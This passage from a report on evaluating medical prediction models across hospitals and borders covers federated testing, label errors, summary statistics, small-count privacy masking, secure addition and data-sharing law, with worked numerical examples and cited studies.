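4. Each hospital downloads the container, checks it and runs the model on its own patients. The predictions stay in the hospital.
5. Another program compares the predictions with the labels and writes a file of results, such as the AUC.
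6. Someone at the hospital reads the file and approves its release. Only then does it go to MedPerf's central server, which gathers the results from all ten hospitals.

The server holds neither patient data nor the model. It logs which model ran on which dataset, so others can trace where a result came from.

The approval in the last step protects patients, but it would also let a hospital withhold a result that embarrassed it. MedPerf's rules allow a committee to give the model's owner a say over publication as well. For the test to be independent, the university would have to rule out both vetoes before anyone saw a result.

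Karargyris and colleagues hope that standard terms will also save time on contracts. A hospital that shares data normally needs an agreement with the recipient, which often takes several months or more. MedPerf's software already sets most of the technical safeguards, so the lawyers have less to negotiate. The paper doesn't measure how much time this saves.

### Why testing reveals less than training

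Hospitals can also use federated training, in which they train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records, then sends a central server the changes in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers). The server combines the changes and sends back a new version of the model. This process usually repeats many times.

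Those changes can reveal information about patients. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit what a model has memorised about the people in its training data, and others that try to reconstruct the data. Hospitals that contribute few patients are easier targets.

A federated evaluation tests the model without training it on the hospital's patients, so the hospital sends out only a short list of figures. Karargyris and colleagues say these generally contain orders of magnitude less information than the model updates sent during training. The hospital can also disconnect the computer from the internet while the model runs, then read the results before sending them. It still has to look out for figures about very small groups, but a person can check for those in a short file, which would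 be impossible with millions of weights.

### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge was MedPerf's biggest test. It was a research competition for software that outlines glioblastomas, a common and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. One part concerned federated training, and the other tested finished models. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*.

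The organisers tested 41 models, five entered for this part of the competition and 36 from an earlier competition. The models were trained on the same public collection of 1,251 cases. The test set had 2,625 cases, more than four times as many as the earlier competition's, from 32 institutions on six continents.

The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the region a model marks with the region an expert marks. If *Y* is the expert's region and *Ŷ* is the model's, then

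Dice = 2 × |*Y* ∩ *Ŷ*| / (|*Y*| + |*Ŷ*|),

where the vertical bars mean the size of a region and *Y* ∩ *Ŷ* is the part that both marked. Suppose the expert marks 1,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), the model marks 800, and 720 of these overlap. The score is 1,440 / 1,800, or 0.8. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match.

The Dice score can hide errors that matter to a patient. If a model outlines a tumour of 1,000 voxels perfectly but misses a second one of 20 voxels elsewhere in the brain, its score is still 0.99. The organisers therefore also measured how far the model's outline was from the reference outline, which is more sensitive to local mistakes.

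The top-ranked model's median Dice score, averaged over three regions of the tumour, was above 0.9 at most institutions, higher than the score of about 0.83 that two experts typically reach with each other when they outline the same tumour. But scores were clearly lower at several institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed badly on some patients, including patients at institutions that had supplied training cases.

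The best models scored about the same within any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among them would therefore learn little from their ranking and much more from testing them on its own scans. Zenk and colleagues concluded that current models may need adapting to each institution before hospitals use them widely, which is close to what Youssef and colleagues argue.

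The organisers could say much less about why the models failed. In some of the worst cases, they found that models had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, missed small separate growths, and marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue. But they could only inspect scans held centrally. For the rest, they had scores and very little information about the patients or the scanners, often because of privacy concerns. If a hospital in B reported a poor score, the university might not be able to tell whether the cause was the model, the scanner or the hospital's labels.

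Setting up the system at every site also took several weeks, even though the organisers had tried it at a few institutions first and given every site a trial run. Sites had different computers and security rules, and some did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers had to convert the models to another format. They diagnosed faults from log files, emails and video calls because they could not work on the machines themselves. Five institutions could run only some of the models, mainly because their graphics processors were incompatible with some of the older ones.

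Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model per patient. Most of the delay came from people waiting for each other's replies. A second round would be quicker because the system is in place. But a permanent testing network would need continuing support, because staff leave and hospitals replace their computers.

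### Checking labels from a distance

A tester who cannot see the records also has to trust the labels. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of the test cases with the organisers. One organiser looked through them and found major errors in the experts' outlines or the images in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or full of noise, some were badly drawn, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases the label marked blood as growing tumour, probably because both look bright on one type of scan.

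This is the most worrying result of the competition, because the institutions had already prepared these cases to a shared protocol and specialists had corrected the outlines. Nobody could make the same check on the cases that stayed at the institutions, which were more than half of the test set. A federated evaluation of a diagnostic model could have similar errors in its reference diagnoses, and the university in C would see only a lower AUC.

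The competition's results barely changed when the organisers left out the 125 cases with errors, but this is only partly reassuring. Zenk and colleagues suggest that the results may have held steady because the training cases contained some of the same mistakes. A model that had learned to label blood as tumour would match a test label with the same error, so its score would not fall.

A related concern is that the way the institutions made the labels may have raised some scores. To save time, sites in the federation had specialists correct outlines drawn by a group of existing models rather than draw their own from scratch. Several of the tested models were built in much the same way as one of those existing models, so they would tend to match any doubtful outline that the specialists let stand.

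To find bad labels without opening every scan, the organisers also ranked the cases by how well each label matched the output of the model that had won the earlier competition. The 20% of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54.4% of the major errors. A reviewer could therefore find about 68 of the 125 major errors by checking about 240 of the 1,201 cases.

This could work well in a federated evaluation. The university could send a strong model along with the one it wanted to test, and ask each hospital to recheck the patients whose labels disagreed most with the strong model's predictions. Someone at the hospital would still have to look at each case, because the label may be right and the strong model wrong. If the hospital deleted those cases instead, it would remove the hardest patients and make the tested model look better. The method also missed nearly half of the errors, so the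 university would need to ask hospitals to recheck a random sample of the other cases too.

### Intensive care records from 13 countries

Hospital records are harder to standardise than brain scans, but a recent study shows that testers can compare them across very different countries without collecting them. In *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, Tracy, Fazla and colleagues (2026) tested a simple score that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital, using seven items including age, blood pressure and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The score is not AI, but the test would work the same way for a more complex model.

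The researchers sent each national or regional registry a study plan, a dictionary defining every item, and a program that selected the patients and calculated the results. Staff at the registries matched their own records to the dictionary, ran the program and returned only totals and measures of performance. Twelve registries covering 13 countries took part, and the largest analysis included 465,790 admissions. (The abstract gives a total of 494,705.)

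Tracy and colleagues had results from a much wider range of patients than testers usually do, including patients in Ethiopia, Ghana, South Africa, Bangladesh, Nepal, Brazil and Uruguay. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no African or Latin American data in the tests they reviewed.

The main analysis used the seven registries that reliably recorded deaths in hospital. The score's AUC ranged from 0.66 in India to 0.80 in Brazil. Its calibration varied much more. In Australia and New Zealand, 42 patients died for every 100 deaths the score predicted, although its AUC there was 0.79. In India, 113 died for every 100 predicted. The researchers had used a version of the score adjusted for Brazil, where 83 died for every 100 predicted. A hospital in Melbourne could use the score to rank patients by how ill they were, but the risks it gave would be far too high.

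The other five registries recorded only whether patients had died in intensive care. In Bangladesh, about six times as many patients died in intensive care as the score predicted. This figure is less reliable because the score was designed to predict a different outcome and the Bangladeshi registry had only 1,221 eligible patients, more than half of whom died.

The researchers approached 40 registries, of which 21 showed interest and 12 finished. Those 12 may have better records or more staff than the rest, so the score could perform differently elsewhere.

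Keeping the records apart also limited the analysis. More than half of the Dutch records didn't show whether the patient had received dialysis or similar treatment. The researchers filled each gap with the most common answer, partly because a better statistical method would have been difficult to run at 12 separate sites. Some errors are hard to resolve from a distance. For the same 176,866 Brazilian admissions, one table in the paper lists 12,602 patients on invasive ventilation and another lists 4,889. This looks like a copying mistake and may not affect the main results, but an outsider would have to ask the Brazilian registry which figure is right.

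A common format for records makes such tests easier. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used such a format to compare 122,251 intensive care stays at three health systems. Their study was mainly about training, but they also tested each type of model at a system where it had not been trained. A conventional model lost 0.079 in AUC on average. A newer type, which learns from each patient's record as a sequence of events, lost 0.025. A hospital's need for its own test may therefore depend on the kind of model it is buying.

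### Models that cannot travel

Anyone can copy a seven-item score, so its inventors risk nothing by sending it abroad. But a company with a commercial model may fear that a hospital, or someone who breaks into the hospital's computers, will copy it. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In 2023 MedPerf's protection for models was still in development, and model owners had to arrange any extra security themselves. Encryption and secure hardware can help, but they add to the technical work, which was already slow in the tumour competition.

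A contract could forbid hospitals to copy or reverse-engineer the model. MedPerf's standard terms are meant to forbid this, along with attempts to extract the patient data used in training. If the company still refuses, a regulator or a large buyer in B could make a test a condition of approval or payment, as the MIDAS researchers propose.

Data law can also restrict the model itself. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from it. If A is in the European Union and the sepsis model has memorised data about some of A's patients, sending the model to B could count as sending that data. The company might need the same standard clauses as for exporting the records.

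This matters more for large models trained on detailed records than for simple equations. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database, and tested it unchanged on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. Such a test requires sending either the model to the records or the records to the model. If the model's weights counted as personal data, either option would send personal data across a border.

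Developers can reduce this risk by adding random noise during training, which limits each patient's influence on the model. Hatherley and colleagues warn that the noise tends to make models less accurate and can harm some groups of patients more than others. A tester with a finished model cannot use this method, because retraining would produce a different model from the one on sale.

A hosted model runs on its vendor's servers and cannot be sent to the data. Karargyris and colleagues plan to let MedPerf test such models with a container that passes patient data to the vendor and returns the model's answers. This would send patient data to the model, which federated evaluation is meant to avoid, but they expect it to be acceptable where the service guarantees compliance with privacy laws such as HIPAA or the GDPR.

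That guarantee would not satisfy a law that requires data to stay in B. The vendor would have to run the model on servers in B or supply a copy. But if the vendor controlled those servers, it could see which cases the university was using and could change the model during the test.

A strict localisation law usually keeps hospitals from using a hosted model in ordinary care as well as in testing, so their patients are not exposed to an untested product. The protection is weaker when patients use a product directly. A law that binds hospitals may not stop people from describing their chest pain to a foreign chatbot, but it can stop researchers from testing the chatbot on hospital records of chest pain.

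### Written cases instead of patients

Researchers can still test a chatbot on invented patients, to whom data law barely applies. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* on 23 February. By contrast, the first independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model took about three years to appear.

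The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. Three doctors decided how urgent each of the 60 cases was on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had made a misleading comment about the symptoms. This gave 16 versions of each case and 960 replies. The study didn't need ethics approval because it involved no real patients.

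In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. All 64 replies were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how often it misses users' emergencies.

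Written cases are better than real records at showing what makes a model change its answer, because real records would rarely contain two patients who differed in only one respect. In one written case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a suicide helpline in all 16 replies, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added only normal laboratory results.

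The researchers published all their cases, so others could check the work. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did so from Australia in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They had the cases but could not use ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so they gave the 60 basic cases to six other models.

The researchers also changed how the models had to answer, which in the original test was with one of four letters. With the original wording, the six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of their replies to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when they asked for a letter again.

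All the errors in the free answers were advice that the scorers placed in the second most urgent category. Many replies told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. It is debatable whether that is a dangerous mistake. The original doctors considered the asthma case an emergency, but the doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed. Written cases avoid the problem of access to records, but testers can still disagree about the right answer, as they do about sepsis.

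The choice of cases affects the result too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89% for six models on 50 written cases, 25 of which needed emergency care. A program that sent everyone to an emergency department would have scored 50% on those cases, but far less among ordinary callers to a clinic, because few of them have an emergency.

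Such tests are more useful for comparing products because they can present every model with the same patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of replies about high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The tests can also show whether a model gives a warning when it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 replies that underestimated an emergency, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all 23.

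A hospital or regulator in B could have local doctors write cases in B's languages about diseases common there, and test every new version of a chatbot on them. It would have to keep some of the cases secret, because developers can train on published cases, as they can on published X-rays.

But written cases leave out much of what makes triage difficult. The writer of a case has already selected and ordered the relevant symptoms, whereas real patients forget details, describe symptoms badly and answer follow-up questions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that performance with real patients is the decisive test for such products, and that human clinicians still do better on it.

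Written cases can't replace patient data for many other clinical models. A program that reads chest X-rays has to be tested on X-rays. The Epic Sepsis Model uses hours of measurements and orders, each with the time it entered the record, and its worst fault was visible only in that timing. Doctors could invent such a record, but they would probably write down the course of sepsis they expected to see. Somebody still has to run the model on the records of B's patients to find out how it performs on them.

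## What summary results can and cannot show

If hospitals in B run the sepsis model themselves, the university in C has to judge it from the figures they send back. If they send the right figures, the university can learn almost as much about the model's performance as it would from the records. Otherwise, it can miss a failure that anyone holding the records could find in minutes. All the figures for hospitals in B in this section are invented for illustration.

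### One bad hospital in a good average

Suppose five hospitals report AUCs of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.61. The average of 0.77 would look respectable in an abstract, but at the fifth hospital the model's AUC is closer to chance (0.5) than to its results elsewhere. Weighting by size can hide this even more. If the fifth hospital had 200 patients and the others 2,000 each, the weighted average would be 0.81.

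The university should obviously publish all five results. But a sixth hospital, which took no part in the test, wants to know how the model might perform on its own patients. A random-effects meta-analysis can estimate this. It assumes that the model's true AUC differs between hospitals, and it separates those differences from the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited number of patients. It yields a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true AUC at a new, similar hospital 95% of the time:

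prediction interval = *m* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

Here *m* is the average AUC, *τ*² is the variance of the true AUCs between hospitals, and *SE* is the standard error of the average, a measure of its uncertainty. The multiplier *t* is 3.18 for five hospitals and falls towards 1.96 as the number of hospitals grows.

Suppose each hospital's AUC has a standard error of 0.02. The variance of the five AUCs is 0.0085. Chance accounts for 0.02², or 0.0004, which leaves 0.0081 for *τ*². *SE*² is 0.0085 / 5, or 0.0017. The interval is therefore 0.77 ± 3.18 × √0.0098, or about 0.45 to 1.09.

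An AUC cannot exceed 1, so statisticians often convert each AUC to log-odds, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), and then convert the resulting interval back. Here that gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.96. On either scale, these five results are of very little use for predicting the AUC at the sixth hospital. Twenty hospitals with the same average and the same *τ*² would give an interval of 0.58 to 0.96 on the original scale, and thousands would narrow it only to about 0.59 to 0.95, because the real differences between hospitals would remain.

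The university needs only the AUC and its standard error from each hospital for this calculation. Access to the patient records would not improve the interval.

Prediction intervals from real data can be almost as wide. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) built a model to predict death after a brain injury and checked it at 35 European hospitals. The average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95. About three-quarters of the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance. At 21 Asian hospitals, the average was 0.75 and the interval was 0.67 to 0.83, so the model's performance varied less in Asia, even though it had not been trained there.

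The average depended on the method. Weighting the European hospitals equally gave 0.75, while weighting them by the precision of their results gave 0.84. A tester should therefore choose the method, including the scale, before seeing the results. Van Klaveren and colleagues found that their European results fitted the method's assumptions better without converting them to log-odds, but *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, the plan for an international study of pregnancy models, uses log-odds because they performed better in simulations.

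Calibration can vary even more. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which is almost perfect. But the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict little more than a third of the true number of cases, or nearly three times the true number.

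Researchers who have the records may still not look for such variation. The developers of QRISK2, a British model of heart disease risk, had records from 176 general practices for their first validation but reported only overall figures. When Riley and colleagues later analysed each of 364 other practices separately, the average AUC was 0.83 and the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. A reporting guideline, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, now strongly encourages researchers to measure these differences and explain how they handled them.

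### When pooling flatters a model

A tester with all the records can pool them and calculate a single AUC, but this can be much worse than averaging separate results. Suppose the model scores every patient at one hospital 0.2 and every patient at another 0.6.

| | Sick patients | Well patients | Score for everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Hospital 2 | 40 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
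| Both, pooled | 50 | 150 | | 0.70 |

The model gives every patient at the same hospital the same score, so it cannot distinguish sick patients from well ones at either hospital. Pooling the data creates 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of a sick and a well patient. In 3,600 pairs, the sick patient is at Hospital 2 and the well one is at Hospital 1, and the model ranks them correctly because it gives Hospital 2 the higher score. In 600 pairs the hospitals are reversed, and the model ranks them wrongly. The other 3,300 pairs are ties within one hospital, which count as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

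The model's scores reflect only that Hospital 2 has more sick patients, which its doctors already know. Van Klaveren and colleagues therefore recommend comparing patients within each hospital when doctors will use a model to choose among their own patients. In their European data, the pooled AUC was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.77 within hospitals. The pooled AUC is useful when someone has to rank patients from several hospitals together, for example to allocate a region's intensive care beds.

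Pooling can also make a model look worse. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model for dialysis patients that researchers trained on three centres at a time and tested on the fourth. The four AUCs were 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.79, an average of 0.66, but the pooled AUC was 0.60. Part of the gap may be because each centre's scores came from a slightly different version of the model. A reader given only the average or the pooled AUC could not tell that the model did worse than chance at one centre.

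For this purpose, a separate summary for each hospital is less misleading than a pooled analysis of the records. A careful tester with the records could calculate both, but a country that releases only each hospital's AUC still gives the university the better measure.

### Groups too small to report

Under privacy rules, hospitals often refuse to release small counts, which could identify a patient. Suppose each of the five hospitals has 8 patients with sepsis from an ethnic minority, and the model catches 4 of them. Across the hospitals it catches 20 of 40, a sensitivity of 50%, compared with 306 of the 360 other patients with sepsis, or 85%.

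If no hospital may report a count under 10, none can report its 8 minority patients or the 4 whose cases the model caught. The hospitals must also withhold the majority's figures, because the university could subtract them from the totals to find the minority's. The university therefore sees only that the model caught 326 of 400 cases overall, or about 82%. With the patient records, it would immediately see that the model misses half of the minority's cases.

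Hospitals and data networks mask small counts in different ways, and some of these methods can mislead a careless tester. *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* (Yu and Weber, 2020) describes two large American networks that show small counts as "≤10 patients". If a model was right for 4 of 8 patients at every hospital, a tester who read each masked count as 10 would see 10 of 10 and conclude that the model was perfect. According to *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, the ENACT network in the United States shifts each count by up to 10 and rounds it to the nearest five. A true 20 of 40 could appear as anything from 10 of 50 to 30 of 30.

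Researchers may leave out groups whose counts are withheld. *A mixed-methods study on the recruitment of patients from ethnic minority groups* compared a London hospital's patients with the people who had joined its research studies. The national data provider withheld every count under 10, and the researchers left those groups out of their main analysis, although the study was about ethnic minorities.

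The hospitals in B can avoid this by adding their counts before anyone applies the threshold, using a method called secure addition. The first hospital splits its count of 4 into five random numbers that add to 4, such as 31, −12, 58, −90 and 17. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals. The others do the same with their counts. Each hospital then adds the five numbers it holds and announces only that sum. The five sums add to 20, the total count, but no hospital has seen another's count. They repeat the procedure for the number of sick patients and get 40. Both totals are above the threshold, so the university can learn that the sensitivity is 50%. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 65%, well below the result for everyone else.

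*VaultDB* (Rogers, Adetoro and colleagues, 2022) reports that three health systems in Chicago tried a more elaborate version on the records of about 600,000 patients. The systems calculated the results jointly on encrypted data and withheld only combined counts under 11. The published figures for 2020 include 442 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with high blood pressure, of whom 80 had it poorly controlled. A system with very few such patients could contribute without revealing how many it had. Simple addition took 5 to 15 seconds, but it would count patients with records at more than one system more than once. The software could also match those patients' records.

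The Chicago systems already shared an ethics board and a common data format, so the trial says little about how long hospitals in different countries would need to agree on such a scheme. Secure addition has some weaknesses of its own:

- It fails if one hospital does not respond. Yu and Weber think this limits the version they tested to small networks, because some hospitals in large ones usually fail to answer even simple queries.
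- If all the hospitals but one share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total to find the last one.
- The total can still identify someone if it is very small, as *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies*, a German study of rare diseases, points out.
- It hides differences between hospitals. A total of 20 could mean 4 of 8 everywhere, or 8 of 8 at two hospitals, 4 of 8 at a third and none at the other two.

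The last weakness matters most to a tester, because a good average can again hide poor results. The university could ask for separate results wherever the counts are large enough and use secure addition only for small groups. Wirth, Kussel and colleagues (2022) offer a tool for secure addition, *EasySMPC*, that needs no programming, though they say that hospitals and researchers still rarely use such methods.

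### Rebuilding the results from bins

A table of counts is nearly enough to calculate an AUC, even though the AUC compares pairs of patients by their individual scores. Suppose the hospitals in B sort 1,000 patients into five bins by predicted risk and report the average prediction and the number of sepsis cases in each bin.

| Predicted risk | Sepsis | No sepsis | Average prediction | Observed rate |
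|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5 | 495 | 2% | 1% |
| 5% to under 10% | 10 | 190 | 7% | 5% |
| 10% to under 20% | 20 | 130 | 15% | 13% |
| 20% to under 40% | 30 | 70 | 28% | 30% |
| 40% or more | 35 | 15 | 55% | 70% |

Every patient with sepsis in a higher bin outranks every patient without it in a lower bin. Only the order within a bin is unknown, and the tester counts those pairs as half. If *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the numbers with and without sepsis in bin *i*, and *P* and *N* are the totals, then

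AUC ≈ (1 / *PN*) × Σ *pᵢ* × (the total of *n* in all lower bins + ½*nᵢ*).

The top bin contributes 35 × (885 + 7.5), or 31,237.5 pairs. The five bins total 78,875 out of 90,000 pairs, an AUC of 0.88. The AUC could range from 0.82, if the model ranked every pair within a bin wrongly, to 0.93, if it ranked them all correctly.

The last two columns give a calibration curve. It shows that the model underestimates risk in the sickest group, predicting 55% when 70% had sepsis. The model still looks very well calibrated overall, because it predicts 102 cases and 100 occurred. The university found the underestimate, which matters to doctors, without seeing any records.

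More bins make the AUC more precise. Cormode and Markov (2022) prove in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* that if *B* bins hold equal numbers of patients and neither outcome is very rare, the error is at most 1/(2*B*), so 50 bins keep it within 0.01. If the scores are spread fairly smoothly, the error shrinks with the square of the number of bins, and 100 bins bring it down to about 0.0001, so in practice binning barely changes the AUC.

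Summary results lose more detail from the calibration curve, because each bin hides the variation inside it. A bin with an average prediction of 15% could include patients predicted at 11%, whose risk the model underestimates, and patients predicted at 19%, whose risk it overestimates. Narrower bins would separate these patients, but each would hold fewer people and might fall below the privacy threshold. The hospitals could securely add their bins together, but the university would then get only the pooled AUC, which can make a model look better than it is.

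Even tables like this can leak information. Cormode and Markov cite research showing that a published ROC curve, the graph used to calculate the AUC, can let someone recover part of the data behind it. Hospitals can protect patients with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that the output would look much the same whether or not any one person was in the data.

Noise distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. Changing each count by 3 hardly affects the count of 495 patients without sepsis in the lowest bin, but could turn the 5 with sepsis into 2 or 8. It could also turn the minority's 20 of 40 into 17 of 43 or 23 of 37, giving a sensitivity of 40% or 62% instead of 50%. In experiments on three large public datasets, Cormode and Markov found that results with noise were accurate with about 10,000 to 100,000 participants, each holding one record. Few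 tests of a model for a rare disease would have that many patients.

A smaller medical example shows how much can go wrong. In *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (2024), Schalk, Rehms and colleagues divided 250 breast cancer patients from a public dataset among five imaginary sites and tested whether a model's AUC was above 0.6. They estimated the AUC by fitting a smooth curve to noisy scores rather than using bins.

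| | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Clearly above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sites' summaries | 0.697 | 0.615 to 0.769 | Yes |
| From the pooled records | 0.679 | 0.598 to 0.751 | No |

The difference was small but reversed the conclusion. The calibration curve had a worse problem, because each site withheld any bin with fewer than five patients, leaving only three of the ten bins complete. In the pooled records, the model's predictions appeared too high in places, but the summaries did not show this. Schalk and colleagues advise caution and recommend their method for sites with large datasets. The average squared error of the predictions was the same whether calculated from the summaries or the pooled records, because each site could send an exact sum over all its patients.

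### Five stroke models in nine databases

OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an international network whose members keep their patient records in a common format, so they can all run the same test program locally. *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used the network to test five published stroke models on women with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

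After rebuilding the models, the researchers tested them on nine databases in the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands within 60 days. They say it usually takes three years or more for a new model to be independently validated. The results for one of the models, ATRIA, in women aged 65 or older were as follows.

| Database | Women | Had a stroke within a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicaid claims | 25,880 | 5.0% | 0.57 |
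| US Medicare supplement claims | 89,156 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Optum claims, US | 110,905 | 4.1% | 0.61 |
| Optum health records, US | 149,906 | 1.3% | 0.62 |
| Columbia University, US | 4,312 | 5.8% | 0.64 |
| Stanford University, US | 3,366 | 1.4% | 0.49 |
| Ajou University, South Korea | 268 | 2.6% | 0.60 |

A database of younger Americans had no women in this age group. The Dutch database came from general practices and did not record strokes treated in hospital, so it produced no result. The Korean hospital had only about seven strokes, so the confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.33 to 0.87. The researchers reported the Korean and Stanford results but left them out of the averages because each had fewer than 100 strokes. The test covered three countries, but its average AUC of 0.61 therefore comes entirely from US data.

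Leaving out Stanford also made the model look more consistent. Stanford's confidence interval was 0.40 to 0.58, so the poor result there is probably not due to chance alone. A random-effects meta-analysis could have included Stanford, with less weight because its sample was smaller.

The test was fast, and no law that keeps health records in their home country would have stopped it. But the summaries leave some results unexplained. Strokes were three times as common in Optum's claims as in its health records. The women in the two databases may have differed, or the health records may have missed strokes treated at other hospitals. Another model, Q-Stroke, had an average AUC of only 0.55, but it relies on details such as family history, smoking and blood pressure, which American claims rarely include. Reps and colleagues think the missing details are the likely reason, but add that the model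 may also not suit Americans, and the AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They did anticipate one such question. Doctors often give anticoagulants to patients at high risk of stroke, and if the drugs prevent a stroke, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The program therefore repeated the analysis without women who had started these drugs before any stroke. The AUCs were similar or slightly higher.

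### Questions that come up later

The university in C can write its program to address any question it thinks of beforehand. Questions that arise only after it sees the results are harder to answer. Suppose it suspects that late blood tests explain the fifth hospital's AUC of 0.61. It could check that afternoon if it held the records, but with only an AUC and a table of bins, it has to write new code, which hospital staff have to approve and run before checking the output.

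New code can apply another definition of sepsis, drop predictions made after treatment began, break the results down by ward, or look for bad data. *Prospective study validating a multidimensional treatment decision score predicting the 24-month outcome* sets out the plan for a multiple sclerosis study in which each of five centres runs a shared script that lists suspect entries for its staff to correct. The study will also calculate the AUC twice, once from the centres' summaries and once from the combined records, which is a sensible check where the law allows records to be combined.

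Code cannot establish whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis. Someone has to look at the scan or the record, as Zenk and colleagues did with the shared tumour scans. If the hospital's staff made the original mistake, they may repeat it when they recheck the case. A summary also goes out of date, and the university has to ask the hospital again to update it.

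Hospitals have a good reason to limit repeat requests. Suppose one query finds 41 patients with sepsis, and the same query excluding women born on a certain day finds 40. Anyone who knows a woman born that day who was in the hospital can guess that she had sepsis, even though both counts are well above 10. Yu and Weber report that American networks rely on audits of researchers' queries to deter this. Adding noise to the counts helps, but each further answer reveals a little more, so a hospital has to add more noise or eventually stop answering.

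The university does not need the same access at every hospital, though. It could collect summaries from all five, see that the model fails at the fifth, and ask to examine records only there, either through a secure processing environment or by sending a doctor to B.

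## Whether cross-border agreements open the data

The university in C needs B's permission to examine records at the one hospital where the sepsis model fails. The European academies and the MIDAS researchers hope governments will make such permission routine by agreeing on common terms. Governments have signed several large agreements on personal or health data in recent years, but these have helped companies and aid officials more than researchers who want to test a model.

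### Research that the GDPR stalled

Europe and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have no workable agreement for sharing data in their joint research. The NIH cannot sign Europe's standard contract clauses, which make the recipient liable for harm to patients and let patients sue. US federal law limits what an agency can promise on both points. Archiving laws may also require a public body to keep records that the contract requires it to delete. Most of the joint projects began before the GDPR, which had no mechanism for updating their agreements.

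The scale of the damage is uncertain. ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM state in their summary that more than 5,000 joint projects were affected in 2019, but that is roughly the number of all joint projects under way at the time, whether or not they shared data.

*Health Research Stymied by Legal Barriers to Safe and Effective Data Sharing*, an interview published by NSHG-PM, a Nordic society for human genetics, reports that at least 40 studies of cancer risk factors had been suspended or delayed. That would be under 1% of 5,000 projects, but the figure covers only one field.

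The academies list several projects that had difficulty sharing European data. The Cohort Consortium of the US National Cancer Institute combines more than 60 long-term studies from around the world, and much of the European contribution had stopped. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium had problems combining European and American data on rare forms of psychosis, bipolar disorder and eating disorders. Cancer registries had no obvious lawful way to send Europeans' data to the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency's offices are in Lyon, but it belongs to the World Health Organization, and the GDPR's transfer rules apply to international organisations as well as to foreign countries.

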